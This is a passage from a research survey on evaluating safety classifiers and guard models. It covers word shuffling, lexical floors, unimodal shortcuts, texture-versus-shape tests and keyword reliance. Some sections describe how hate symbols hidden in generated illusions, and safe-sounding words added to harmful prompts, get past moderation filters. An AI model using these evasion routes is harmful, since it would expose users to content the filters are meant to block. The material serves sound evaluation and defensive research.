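Shuffled text can also change a classifier's score simply because it is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on shuffled text and tested them on ordinary text. On three tasks, the model that had also been pre-trained on shuffled text beat the normally pre-trained one. They suggest that a normally pre-trained model represents shuffled and ordinary sentences so differently that what it learns from one kind transfers poorly to the other. A drop in accuracy on shuffled prompts may reflect the same mismatch.

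A sham alteration can measure how much of a shuffling effect comes from the text merely looking odd. It makes the input as odd as the real alteration does but leaves the relevant information intact. For a prompt filter, a researcher could add a harmless paragraph to each request and shuffle only that paragraph. If this changes nearly as many verdicts as shuffling the request does, most of the effect comes from the presence of garbled text.

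Alternatively, developers can let the classifier reject garbled input, so that it doesn't have to label it harmful or harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained models to recognise invalid text and reported no loss of accuracy on normal text.

### Some benchmarks don't require word order

A guard model can't show that it understands word order on a benchmark that can be solved from vocabulary alone. The lexical floor, which is the best bag-of-words classifier's score on a benchmark, shows how serious this problem is. Suppose the floor is 93% and a guard model scores 95%. If its accuracy drops to 93% on shuffled text, the model may not understand word order, or it may understand it very well but rarely need it on this benchmark. On pairs with the same words and opposite labels, the floor is exactly 50%, so a high score is much stronger evidence that the model understands word order.

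Nobody knows which bag-of-words classifier is best, so the score of any particular one is only a lower limit on the floor. The comparison can also be uneven, because a bag-of-words classifier trained on the benchmark's own training examples learns quirks of that collection that a guard model trained elsewhere had no chance to learn.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, offer a finer measure. They train one model with the text and another without it, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct label:

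usable information = average of [log₂ *p*(label, given the text) − log₂ *p*(label, given nothing)]

In a collection of social-media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave BERT 0.724 bits of information about the label. Raising the probability of the correct label from one third to two thirds is a gain of one bit. When researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds as much. A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise hate speech that contains no slurs.

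On SNLI, an inference benchmark similar to MNLI, models trained on shuffled text kept 92% to 95% of the usable information, depending on the label. Models given only the hypothesis, without the premise, kept about half.

### When half the input settles the label

The same problem arises when an input has two parts. Asking how to serve a dish is harmful if the attached photograph shows spoiled food and harmless if the food is fresh, but asking for a description of the dish is harmless either way. A safety classifier should use both the photograph and the text, but it may be able to solve a benchmark using only one of them.

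Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, checked five public benchmarks for this. One of their tools was conditional label entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the image is known. It needs only the labels, and no classifier:

*H*(label | image) = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × [−*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ − (1 − *p*ᵢ) log₂(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

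Here *n*ᵢ is the number of items with image *i*, *N* is the total number of items, and *p*ᵢ is the share of that image's items labelled harmful. An image with one harmful and one harmless request contributes one bit, because both labels are equally likely given the image. An image whose requests all have the same label contributes zero.

| Benchmark | Images | Images with several requests | Label entropy given the image, in bits | AUROC from pixel colours |
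|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MSSBench | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MOSSBench, type 2 | 76 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 557 | 0.716 | 0.99 |
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 236 | 0.045 | 1.00 |

A zero in the fourth column can mislead, because an image that occurs only once contributes zero automatically. Such images account for nearly all of the VSCBench result. In MSSBench, however, every image occurs with several requests and its label never changes, so the image does determine the label.

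Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on coarse colour statistics. It did well on three of the benchmarks even though it could not recognise objects. It was close to chance on VSCBench and MSSBench, but probes using only a vision-language model's internal representation of the image ranked unseen photographs with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues call all of these shortcuts, which seems too harsh for the last result. VSCBench and MSSBench keep the request fixed and vary the picture, so a probe that recognises a hazardous scene may be doing what their makers intended. The result does show that neither benchmark can establish whether a classifier combines the picture with the request.

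In a separate audit, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that the unsafe photographs in the chat part of MSSBench tend to have larger pixel dimensions. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better, with 88.4%. The colour check had missed this cue, so a clean audit rules out only the cues that the auditor tested.

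The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a model uses it. On a corrected set of 88 pairs, the size rule fell to chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

### A changed verdict does not show that the information helped

An ablation can be fixed or retrained. In a fixed ablation, the researcher trains a classifier on normal inputs and tests it on altered ones, as Pham and colleagues did. This measures how that particular classifier reacts to the change. In a retrained ablation, the researcher trains a new classifier on altered inputs and compares its performance with the original's to test whether a classifier needs the missing information.

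Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same data and got results that seem to conflict. They trained linear probes at four depths in each of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. With two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, there were 16 configurations. The probes read the final token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed both the image and the request.

The fixed ablation replaced each request with neutral filler or a different request. Between 6.3% and 32.2% of verdicts flipped, which looks like good evidence that the probes used the request. However, when new probes were trained on activations computed without the request, they ranked harmful items at least as well as the old ones in 15 of the 16 configurations. In the remaining configuration, AUROC fell by less than 0.004, while one probe gained 0.20.

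In both benchmarks the image determines the label, so the request adds no useful information. Changing the request still flipped some predictions, because almost any change to the input shifts a probe's score a little, and some scores cross the threshold.

These figures come from a split that allowed the same photograph to appear in both training and test data, as happened for 58.5% of the MSSBench items. When the researchers kept each photograph on one side of the split, dropping the request did not lower performance in 12 of 16 configurations and lowered it by less than 0.02 in the other four, so the conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form. The leak had a much larger effect on another result. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms in both cases, a probe on the image representation in Qwen3-VL detected 88.0% of the hazardous MSSBench items under the leaky split and 29.9% under the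 clean one.

A null result like this needs a positive control, a case in which the missing information is known to matter. Without one, the null result might only mean that the method can't detect an effect. Zhang and colleagues used 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. Removing the request and retraining reduced the AUROC to exactly 0.5, a loss of 0.37 to 0.46.

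An alteration can easily have unintended effects. Qwen3-VL processes the image before the request, so removing the request should leave its representation of the image unchanged, but at first the representation moved. In one comparison at the deepest layer, deleting the request moved it by 2.06, but deleting the request and adding meaningless filler to restore the original length moved it by 2.60. The cause was rounding error that varied with input length, and the difference disappeared once all versions had the same length.

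The result for the fixed filter still matters to anyone who runs such a probe. A filter that changes up to a third of its verdicts because of an irrelevant request fails the invariance test, even if a retrained filter might pass. But these changes are not evidence that the filter understands requests.

Retraining can also mislead when prompts contain redundant information. If a prompt contains both "murder" and "kill", a filter retrained without one of those words can use the other, so its accuracy may barely drop even if the original filter relied on the missing word. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows the same effect inside small sequence models. Jiang deleted the direction in the activations that a probe had used, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the old one (0.988 versus 0.987 in one case) because the activations held the same information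 elsewhere.

On one task, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy even though the information was still available. So neither a large loss nor a small one could show whether the models needed the information. The test became meaningful only after Jiang had repeatedly removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced their accuracy by less than 3%.

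### Crossing two factors

Each of the 198 photographs came with both labels, so the image alone could not predict the label, but the request alone could. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with a grey rectangle, a probe in Qwen3-VL still reached an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 for the matching probe that had access to the photographs. Alarming words did not fully explain this result, since the text-only probes scored above 0.97 on the 133 pairs without any term from an 80-word list of hazards.

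To close both routes at once, they built a crossed design from MSSBench. Each group of four items combines two scenes with two requests, and only one combination is harmful:

| | Request to act ("How do I serve this?") | Request to describe ("What is in this picture?") |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe scene** (fresh food) | harmless | harmless |
| **Hazardous scene** (spoiled food) | **harmful** | harmless |

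The classifier has to give the harmful item the highest score of the four. A classifier that sees only the request must give both items in the "act" column the same score, *a*, and both items in the "describe" column the same score, *d*.

- If *a* is higher than *d*, the harmful item ties for first place with the request to serve fresh food. Breaking the tie at random gives the right answer half the time.
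- If *d* is higher, the harmful item never comes first.
- If the scores are equal, all four items tie and the right answer comes up a quarter of the time.

The best possible result is therefore 50%. A classifier that sees only the image has the same ceiling, with rows in place of columns.

An ordinary AUROC would hide this. When *a* is higher than *d*, the harmful item scores higher than two of the three harmless ones and ties with the third, which counts as half. The AUROC is then 2.5/3, or 0.83, even though the classifier did not use the picture. Crossed designs also suit other pairs of factors, such as a prompt's format and context.

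Across 600 such groups, no probe given only one kind of input scored above 50%. Probes on the joint activations ranked the harmful item first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL, a third of the way into the model, and in 93.0% for SmolVLM2, at a similar depth. These probes must have used information about both the scene and the request.

A probe can score well even if the model does not combine the image and the request into a judgment of danger. Zhang and colleagues tested this by processing the image and the request separately, placing the two sets of activations side by side, and training a probe on the result. The probe scored 93.0% for Qwen3-VL and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. Processing the image and the request together added only 2.8 and 7.1 points, respectively.

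Adding separate scores for the scene and the request can be enough to pick out the harmful item. If an item gets one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act, the harmful item, which has both, gets two points, and the other three get one, one and none. A stricter design would make each request harmful in one scene and harmless in the other. For example, sounding a fire alarm is harmless when the picture shows smoke and harmful when it doesn't, and telling everyone to stay at their desks is the reverse. Under any additive rule, the two harmful items' scores then add up to the same total as the two harmless items' scores, so the rule can't rank both harmful items above both harmless ones.

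The requests to describe also came from a bank of only eight sentences, and the researchers did not test the probes on new ones. The probes may have learned to recognise those sentences rather than the difference between looking and acting. Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on images from one public benchmark did poorly on another, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, and changing the threshold can't improve a poor ranking.

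### A short protocol

1. Before testing the filter, estimate the benchmark's lexical floor. If each item has several parts, compute the label entropy given each part. If the floor is close to the filter's score, look for other test items first.
2. Add pairs with the same words and opposite labels, or cross the two factors of interest, so that the cue under suspicion can't predict the label.
3. Keep items that share a text, an image or a template on the same side of the split between training and test data.
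4. Shuffle whole words, and redraw until no original neighbours remain together.
5. Ask people to label a sample of the shuffled texts, and set aside those on which they disagree.
6. Run the filter on the original texts, the shuffled texts, a sham alteration of the same length, and the shuffled words in the order that a language model considers most likely.
7. If possible, retrain the filter on shuffled text, and repeat the comparison on a task where order is known to matter.

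Outsiders can't retrain a commercial filter, so they have to stop at step 6. They can measure how removing word order changes the filter's output, but not whether a filter trained without word order would have done as well.

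## Do image classifiers go by texture or shape, and do image filters do the same?

Patch shuffling, the image counterpart of shuffling words, cuts a picture into squares and rearranges them. Doing this to a photograph of a cat keeps the fur but destroys the cat's outline. Texture, the fine pattern that repeats across a surface, corresponds roughly to vocabulary, and overall shape corresponds to word order. A classifier that relied on texture would still label the scrambled picture a cat.

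Most of this research concerns ordinary object recognition, not safety. It usually uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect small patterns in an image and combine them layer by layer. CNNs could still classify images whose shapes researchers had scrambled, which suggested that texture might be enough. This result counted against a common view that CNNs combine small patterns into whole shapes and so recognise a car, for example, by the arrangement of its wheels and windows.

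### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers go by texture or shape using cue conflicts, images in which the two cues point to different labels. They made these images by style transfer, which combines the shape from one picture, such as a cat, with the texture from another, such as a close-up of elephant skin. A trained network measures which patterns occur where in the cat picture, and which patterns occur together in the elephant picture, regardless of where. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches the cat picture on the first measurement and the elephant picture on the second.

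The result is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the original cat image a tabby with 71% probability and the combined image an Indian elephant with 64%.

The full set had 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues built them only from pictures that all four of their CNNs had classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat in the combined image could at least recognise the original one. They summarised the answers in a single number:

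shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a classifier labels 200 cue-conflict images. It names the shape for 30 of them, the texture for 90, and something else for the other 80. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. The other 80 answers don't count, which can make the number misleading. A classifier that named the shape for 15 of the same images and the texture for 5 would have a shape bias of 75%, although it recognised only half as many shapes.

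People relied on shape far more than the networks did. Ten observers saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, having been told there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The whole study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, but the 95.9% comes from these ten people.

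The CNNs also did worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but this is weaker evidence because such pictures were unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs. The cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they have the colours and surface detail of photographs.

### The training data matters more than the network

Training puts little pressure on a network to learn shapes if it can classify images well without them. BagNets test whether this is possible. A BagNet is a CNN restricted to small squares of the image, so it can't learn how distant parts fit together, which makes it the closest vision equivalent of a bag-of-words classifier. On ImageNet, the correct category was among a BagNet's top five predictions for 70.0% of images with squares 9 pixels wide and 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Small patches alone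 are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, which is something like a high lexical floor in text.

Geirhos and colleagues then made a version of ImageNet in which texture was useless. They repainted every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a lemur kept its outline but not the texture of its fur. After retraining on these pictures, the BagNet with the smallest squares got 10.0% right by the same measure, while a ResNet-50 got 79.0%. The retrained ResNet-50's shape bias was 81%, up from 22%. To make sure the network had not just adapted to one kind of artificial image, the researchers repainted the training pictures with a different style-transfer program from the one used to make the cue-conflict test.

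Training on repainted pictures also transferred to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures had the right answer among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs did so for 16.4% of repainted ones.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that much milder changes than repainting also make networks rely more on shape. Developers usually train with data augmentation, which means altering the pictures at random to give the network more variety. A standard alteration is to crop each picture to a random piece, which can be as small as 8% of the original and might show a patch of fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from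 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in three other networks.

Combining changes raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 further. Distorting the colours brought it to 25.8%, adding blur brought it to 30.7%, and adding noise brought it to 36.1%. It rose to 48.7% when each crop also had to cover at least 64% of the picture, and to 62.2% with more frequent alterations and longer training.

The underlying counts show that the network did recognise more shapes. It named the shape for 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, up from 11.7%, and the texture for 23.3%, down from 48.4%. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, counting only its first guess, fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, because texture helps to classify those pictures and the network relied on it less.

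Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn. They used figures in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of little S's. Networks trained to name the large letter learned to do so at least as accurately as networks trained to name the small ones. Even in networks trained on ImageNet, the later layers contained more information about shape than the final answers reflected, so a network may represent a shape without using it.

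### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images were unfair to the networks. The transferred texture often included colours and bits of outline, so a "texture" answer could depend on more than texture. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. Human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

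Their alternative is a suppression test, an ablation that weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph. They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures, again into 16 categories. This time people chose from a list of words and could answer "not clear".

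| | Accuracy kept, 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet, a compact CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The fine shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than the smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the comparison to all 1,000 ImageNet categories, 88.0% of which depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls, which are mostly texture.

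The cues that networks relied on changed with the kind of picture. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied much more on texture, and several trained on medical images relied heavily on colour. An image filter could therefore rely on different cues from the ones networks use for everyday objects.

However, the shuffle removed more of its target cue than the smoothing filter did. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure and all of the texture, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the edge structure. Part of the gap between the 28% and 80% results may therefore reflect how much of each cue was removed. The researchers acknowledge that no alteration fully suppresses a cue. They also note that shuffling adds artificial edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network for reasons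 unrelated to shape.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A forced-choice test shows whether a classifier follows shape or texture when both are present, while a suppression test shows what it can do when one is weakened. The two tests can give different results even for a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each category and answers only if the total exceeds 4. A photograph of a cat earns 5 points for "cat" from its shape and 3 from its texture.

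- Without the texture, 5 points remain and the answer is still "cat".
- Without the shape, only 3 points remain and the classifier gives no answer.
- In a cue-conflict image, elephant skin covers the object and the background. If the larger area doubles the texture's contribution, "elephant" gets 6 points and "cat" gets 5.

The suppression test suggests that this classifier depends on shape, but its shape bias on cue-conflict images would be zero. Both results are correct, because the suppression test measures its behaviour on ordinary photographs, while the cue-conflict test measures its behaviour when the texture is unusually strong.

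People show the opposite pattern. They nearly always chose the shape when shape and texture conflicted, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when a 3 × 3 shuffle broke up the overall shape. They can evidently use other cues when they have to.

Some of the dispute is also about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has its own shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a small part as local shape. A network that relied on details a few dozen pixels wide would therefore count as texture-biased in the first study and as dependent on local shape in the second.

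The BagNets seem to contradict the suppression test too. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each square of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. A BagNet with squares of roughly that size did well on ImageNet, but the basic ResNet-50 did badly when such squares were shuffled. This is probably because the BagNet had learned from small squares, as in a retrained ablation, while the ResNet-50 had trained on whole pictures, as in a fixed ablation. The scores are not directly comparable, since the two tests used different categories and counted right answers differently.

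### Square patches are a poor fit for some models

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut each image into small squares and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues warn that patch shuffling is "potentially less meaningful" for these models because earlier research found them resilient to it. A transformer may stay accurate on shuffled squares because of how it processes images rather than because it relies on texture.

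They looked for a better way to separate shape from texture. To isolate shape, they used a filter that spreads colour along edges but not across them, which removes texture and keeps outlines. To isolate texture, they tried several kinds of scrambling, including shuffling the squares of an 8 × 8 grid and dividing the picture into 32 irregular cells, each filled with a random piece of the same picture. They measured a model's accuracy on the shape version and on the texture version, divided each by the average across all models, and then divided the shape result by the sum of the two. A value above 0.5 indicates a lean towards shape.

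They then ranked 43 models by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the cue-conflict test. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.905 with irregular cells but only 0.268 with square patches.

The comparison is not quite fair to patch shuffling, because the grid had 64 pieces and the irregular division had 32, so the squares were smaller on average and did more damage. Diamond-shaped pieces, which don't line up with a transformer's squares, did even worse (−0.296), apparently because all the models classified those pictures very poorly. Alignment with the transformer's squares therefore can't be the whole explanation. Agreement with the cue-conflict test also counts in a method's favor only if that test is right, which Burgert and colleagues dispute. Still, a conclusion that changes with the shape and size of the pieces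 needs checking with more than one kind of scrambling.

### Models that take text and images

Vision-language models combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, with a language model that answers questions about it. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict images to many of these models, all now outdated, and asked which of the 16 categories fitted each image best. Most models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above the older CNNs but far below people. GPT-4V was an outlier at 48%, and it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

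Altering the images changed the models' shape bias. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model, had a shape bias of 59.2% on the unaltered images. Shuffling patches reduced it to 8.4%, and adding random noise, which obscures fine texture, raised it to 89.5%. A larger model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 6.1% to 91.7%. Accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance, so the models could evidently use either cue when the other was damaged.

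Rewording the question had a smaller effect. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 varied between 49% and 72%, with almost no loss of accuracy. People are also hard to steer. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that the human observers in the original study still had a shape bias of about 70% after being told to go by texture.

In the three models whose probabilities the researchers examined, the choice between the cues was nearly all or nothing. When LLaVA-NeXT labelled an image with both cat and elephant cues a cat, it rarely ranked elephant second. Its top two answers included both cues only 17.7% of the time. The image encoder had passed on information about both, but the language model had effectively discarded one. A safety filter's confidence score may therefore show little trace of a harmful cue if the model favours the other cue.

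### Hateful messages in harmless scenes

Whether an image filter needs shape probably depends on the type of harm. A gore filter might do well on texture alone, since blood looks much the same in small squares, while a hate symbol filter should need shape, because a swastika cut into squares becomes a set of short lines. Patch shuffling could test both guesses, but the two image moderation studies described below used a different approach.

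*Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), by Qu, Yang and colleagues, tested whether moderation systems detect hateful messages hidden in AI-generated illusions. The local detail in these images shows a harmless scene, such as a street or a forest, while the picture as a whole forms a slur or a hate symbol. People often notice the message more easily from a distance. Three members of the team checked the images and kept 1,571 in which the message was complete. People could spot it straight away in 1,031 of these, but needed a blurred or smaller version, or a hint, for the other 540.

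The researchers ran six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on these images and, for comparison, on 62 plain images that showed the same slurs and symbols openly. The table gives the share of images that each classifier and two of the vision-language models flagged.

| System | Slurs, shown openly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, shown openly | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
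| Q16 (open source) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft, multimodal | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Microsoft, images only | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's Omni | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

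The four commercial classifiers (two from Microsoft, one each from Google and OpenAI) flagged almost none of the hidden messages, but they also missed most of the messages in plain view, so their failure on the illusions is little evidence about shape. Q16 and GPT-4o recognised most or all of the messages in plain view, so their results on the illusions are better evidence. Even among the illusions that people spotted at once, GPT-4o flagged only 5.3% of the slurs and 4.0% of the symbols.

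GPT-4o obviously had the knowledge to recognise these slurs and symbols, but it might have detected them and still not labelled a pretty landscape hateful. Qu and colleagues therefore also asked the vision-language models to name the hidden content, and added 260 illusions that contained only a digit. The best model, Gemini 2, named the digit in 9.5% of them, so the models were missing the large shape itself, regardless of its meaning.

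Hints helped little, even when the models were told that the image was an illusion and asked to look for disguised letters or symbols, or were led through the search step by step. LLaVA-NeXT with the step-by-step prompt had the highest detection rates in any of these set-ups, at 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols. This fits the finding that prompt wording shifts shape bias only moderately.

Blurring the images and then increasing the contrast worked far better, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Most ablations remove something useful, but this one removed harmless detail that had interfered with detection. This is good evidence that the fine detail caused many of the misses, rather than a lack of information about the shape.

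Every image in that test was hateful, so a filter that flagged anything blurry would have scored 100%. The detection rates don't measure how many harmless pictures the filter would flag after the same treatment.

The local detail in these illusions is a full scene, with trucks and buildings that have shapes of their own, so they also differ somewhat from a cat with elephant skin. They are closer to the large letters made of small ones. A filter that described the scene correctly but missed the message may have used shape well, but at too small a scale. The result is therefore better evidence that these systems made little use of the overall layout than that they relied on texture.

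### Comparing several versions of an image

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, built a detector for the same illusions and tested it on harmless ones as well. It works in four steps:

1. Make seven versions of the image: the original, one with more contrast, one that emphasises outlines, three that separate foreground from background, and one with heavy blur.
2. Do the same to every entry in a library of known slurs, symbols and harmless digits.
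3. Use CLIP, the image encoder trained on captioned pictures, to compare each version of the image with the matching version of each library entry.
4. Weight the seven versions according to how useful each is likely to be for this image, find the best match, and decide whether the image is harmful.

For each library entry, the match is a weighted sum:

match = *τ* × (*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*₇*s*₇)

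Here *s* is the similarity between two matching versions, *a* is the weight of that version, and *τ* is a scaling factor. The weights add up to 1, and a small network learns to set them for each image. The network relied mainly on the blurred version for slurs, but for clearly visible symbols it also gave substantial weight to the versions that separate foreground from background.

Chen and Soydaner's detector caught 95.9% of harmful images and passed 90.6% of harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 93.2%. Fixed filters without any training, such as a single blur, reached about 60% balanced accuracy at most because they raised many false alarms. The earlier gains from blurring may therefore overstate how well it would work in practice, although this comparison used CLIP, not GPT-4o.

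A version of the detector that received only the original image reached 79.5% after training, even though its training data did not include the specific messages in the test. Qu and colleagues had traced the failures to image encoders such as CLIP, which grouped the illusions by scene and not by message. But this detector was trained on CLIP's output, so that output must retain some information about the hidden message. As with the CNNs trained on ImageNet, much of the problem seems to be that classifiers don't use the shape information they have.

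Weighting all seven versions equally gave 89.1%, so most of the remaining gain came from including the versions. Learning the weights added about four points, not much more than the standard deviation between training runs (3.1 points).

The detector needs a library of known messages, and it did worse when whole families of symbols were missing from its training data. All the harmless illusions in the test contained digits, so its 90.6% score does not measure how often it would flag an ordinary photograph or an illusion containing a harmless word.

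Chen and Soydaner also gave the seven versions to a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, using 112 illusions that contained text or objects. It named the hidden content in 17.0% of the originals and in 98.2% when it could use all the versions. With shrinking alone, which had worked nearly perfectly for a much larger model from the same family, it succeeded in only 2.7%. The 98.2% counts an answer as right if any version produced it, so the model had several chances per image. A filter that blocked an image whenever any version looked hateful would have as many chances to raise a false alarm.

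## Do text filters and guard models judge by vocabulary?

Only two published studies seem to have scrambled the words given to a text safety classifier. *Trawling for Trolling* (Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) tested a trolling classifier on text with its words in random order. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the words in a guard model's prompts, but only as a step in correcting the model's scores. Other researchers have changed the wording in other ways.

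### A trolling classifier with scrambled input

Hitkul and colleagues collected 12,490 posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia's discussion pages. Three annotators sorted them into five classes: normal, profanity, trolling, derogatory and hate speech. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and ran three ablations.

| What they changed | Accuracy |
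|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% |
| Scrambled the words of each test item | 62.4% |
| Deleted about half the words and kept the others in order | 60.8% |
| Shuffled the labels and retrained the model | 40.2% |

The last row is mainly a baseline. A model trained on random labels can learn only which label is most common. "Normal" accounts for 40.5% of the dataset, so a classifier that always gave that answer would score about 40%. BERT beat that baseline by about 35 points on intact text and 22 points on scrambled text, so it kept roughly 63% of its advantage without the original word order.

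A naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that usually works from word counts, scored 64.4% on the same data, slightly more than BERT on scrambled text. So some of BERT's drop probably came from trouble with jumbled input rather than a lack of information. Deleting half the words did slightly more damage than scrambling all of them, which also suggests that vocabulary mattered a lot, though deletion also separates some neighbouring words.

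Hitkul and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, taking the drops as a sign that the dataset is "largely devoid" of misleading cues and that the model depends on the entire message. But the average drop they cite includes the label shuffling, which can't show what the original model relied on. Their separate search for cues counted only words and phrases that occurred in a single class, so it missed words that were much more common in one class than in another. For instance, gender-related terms of abuse appeared in 36% of derogatory items and 3% of normal ones.

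The five classes also make the result hard to apply to a filter that only has to separate harmful from harmless text. A verdict that changed from "hate speech" to "derogatory" after scrambling counted as an error, although such a filter would block the post either way. The annotators often disagreed about such cases too. For about half of the derogatory items, one of the three would have chosen "trolling".

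The drop is similar to the one on film reviews, where Taware and colleagues found that BERT still correctly classified 83% of the reviews it had got right before scrambling. On the trolling data, accuracy on scrambled text was also 83% of accuracy on intact text. The two measures differ slightly, but these results don't suggest that detecting offensive language depends on word order much more or less than other simple classification tasks do.

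### Keywords in guard models

*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) describes older abuse detectors that relied on slurs and profanity, and so missed abuse without those words and flagged harmless posts that contained them. Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guard models, which are much larger, still rely on keywords.

To find candidate keywords in a guard model's training data, they scored each word *w* for each label *y*:

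LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log[*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)]

Local mutual information (LMI) is high when a word and a label often occur together and the word makes the label more likely than usual. In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt by this measure were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The safe examples were typically questions, while the harmful ones tended to be commands that began with words such as "Write" or "Create". A guard model could therefore learn to rely on whether a prompt is a question or a command rather than on words about weapons or slurs.

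In one test, the researchers built prompts from randomly chosen harm-associated words. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these lists as the lists grew longer, more so than with lists of random words. Tasawong and colleagues count every flag as an error because a list of words contains no request. That is debatable, as it is for scrambled prompts, but the comparison with random words shows that the choice of words had an effect.

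In the other test, they added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones. NemoGuard then missed up to 135 prompts (20%) and WildGuard up to 20 (3%). The models' reported detection rates on the unaltered prompts imply about 40 misses for NemoGuard and about 5 for WildGuard. So the extra words changed some verdicts, but both models still caught most of the harmful prompts.

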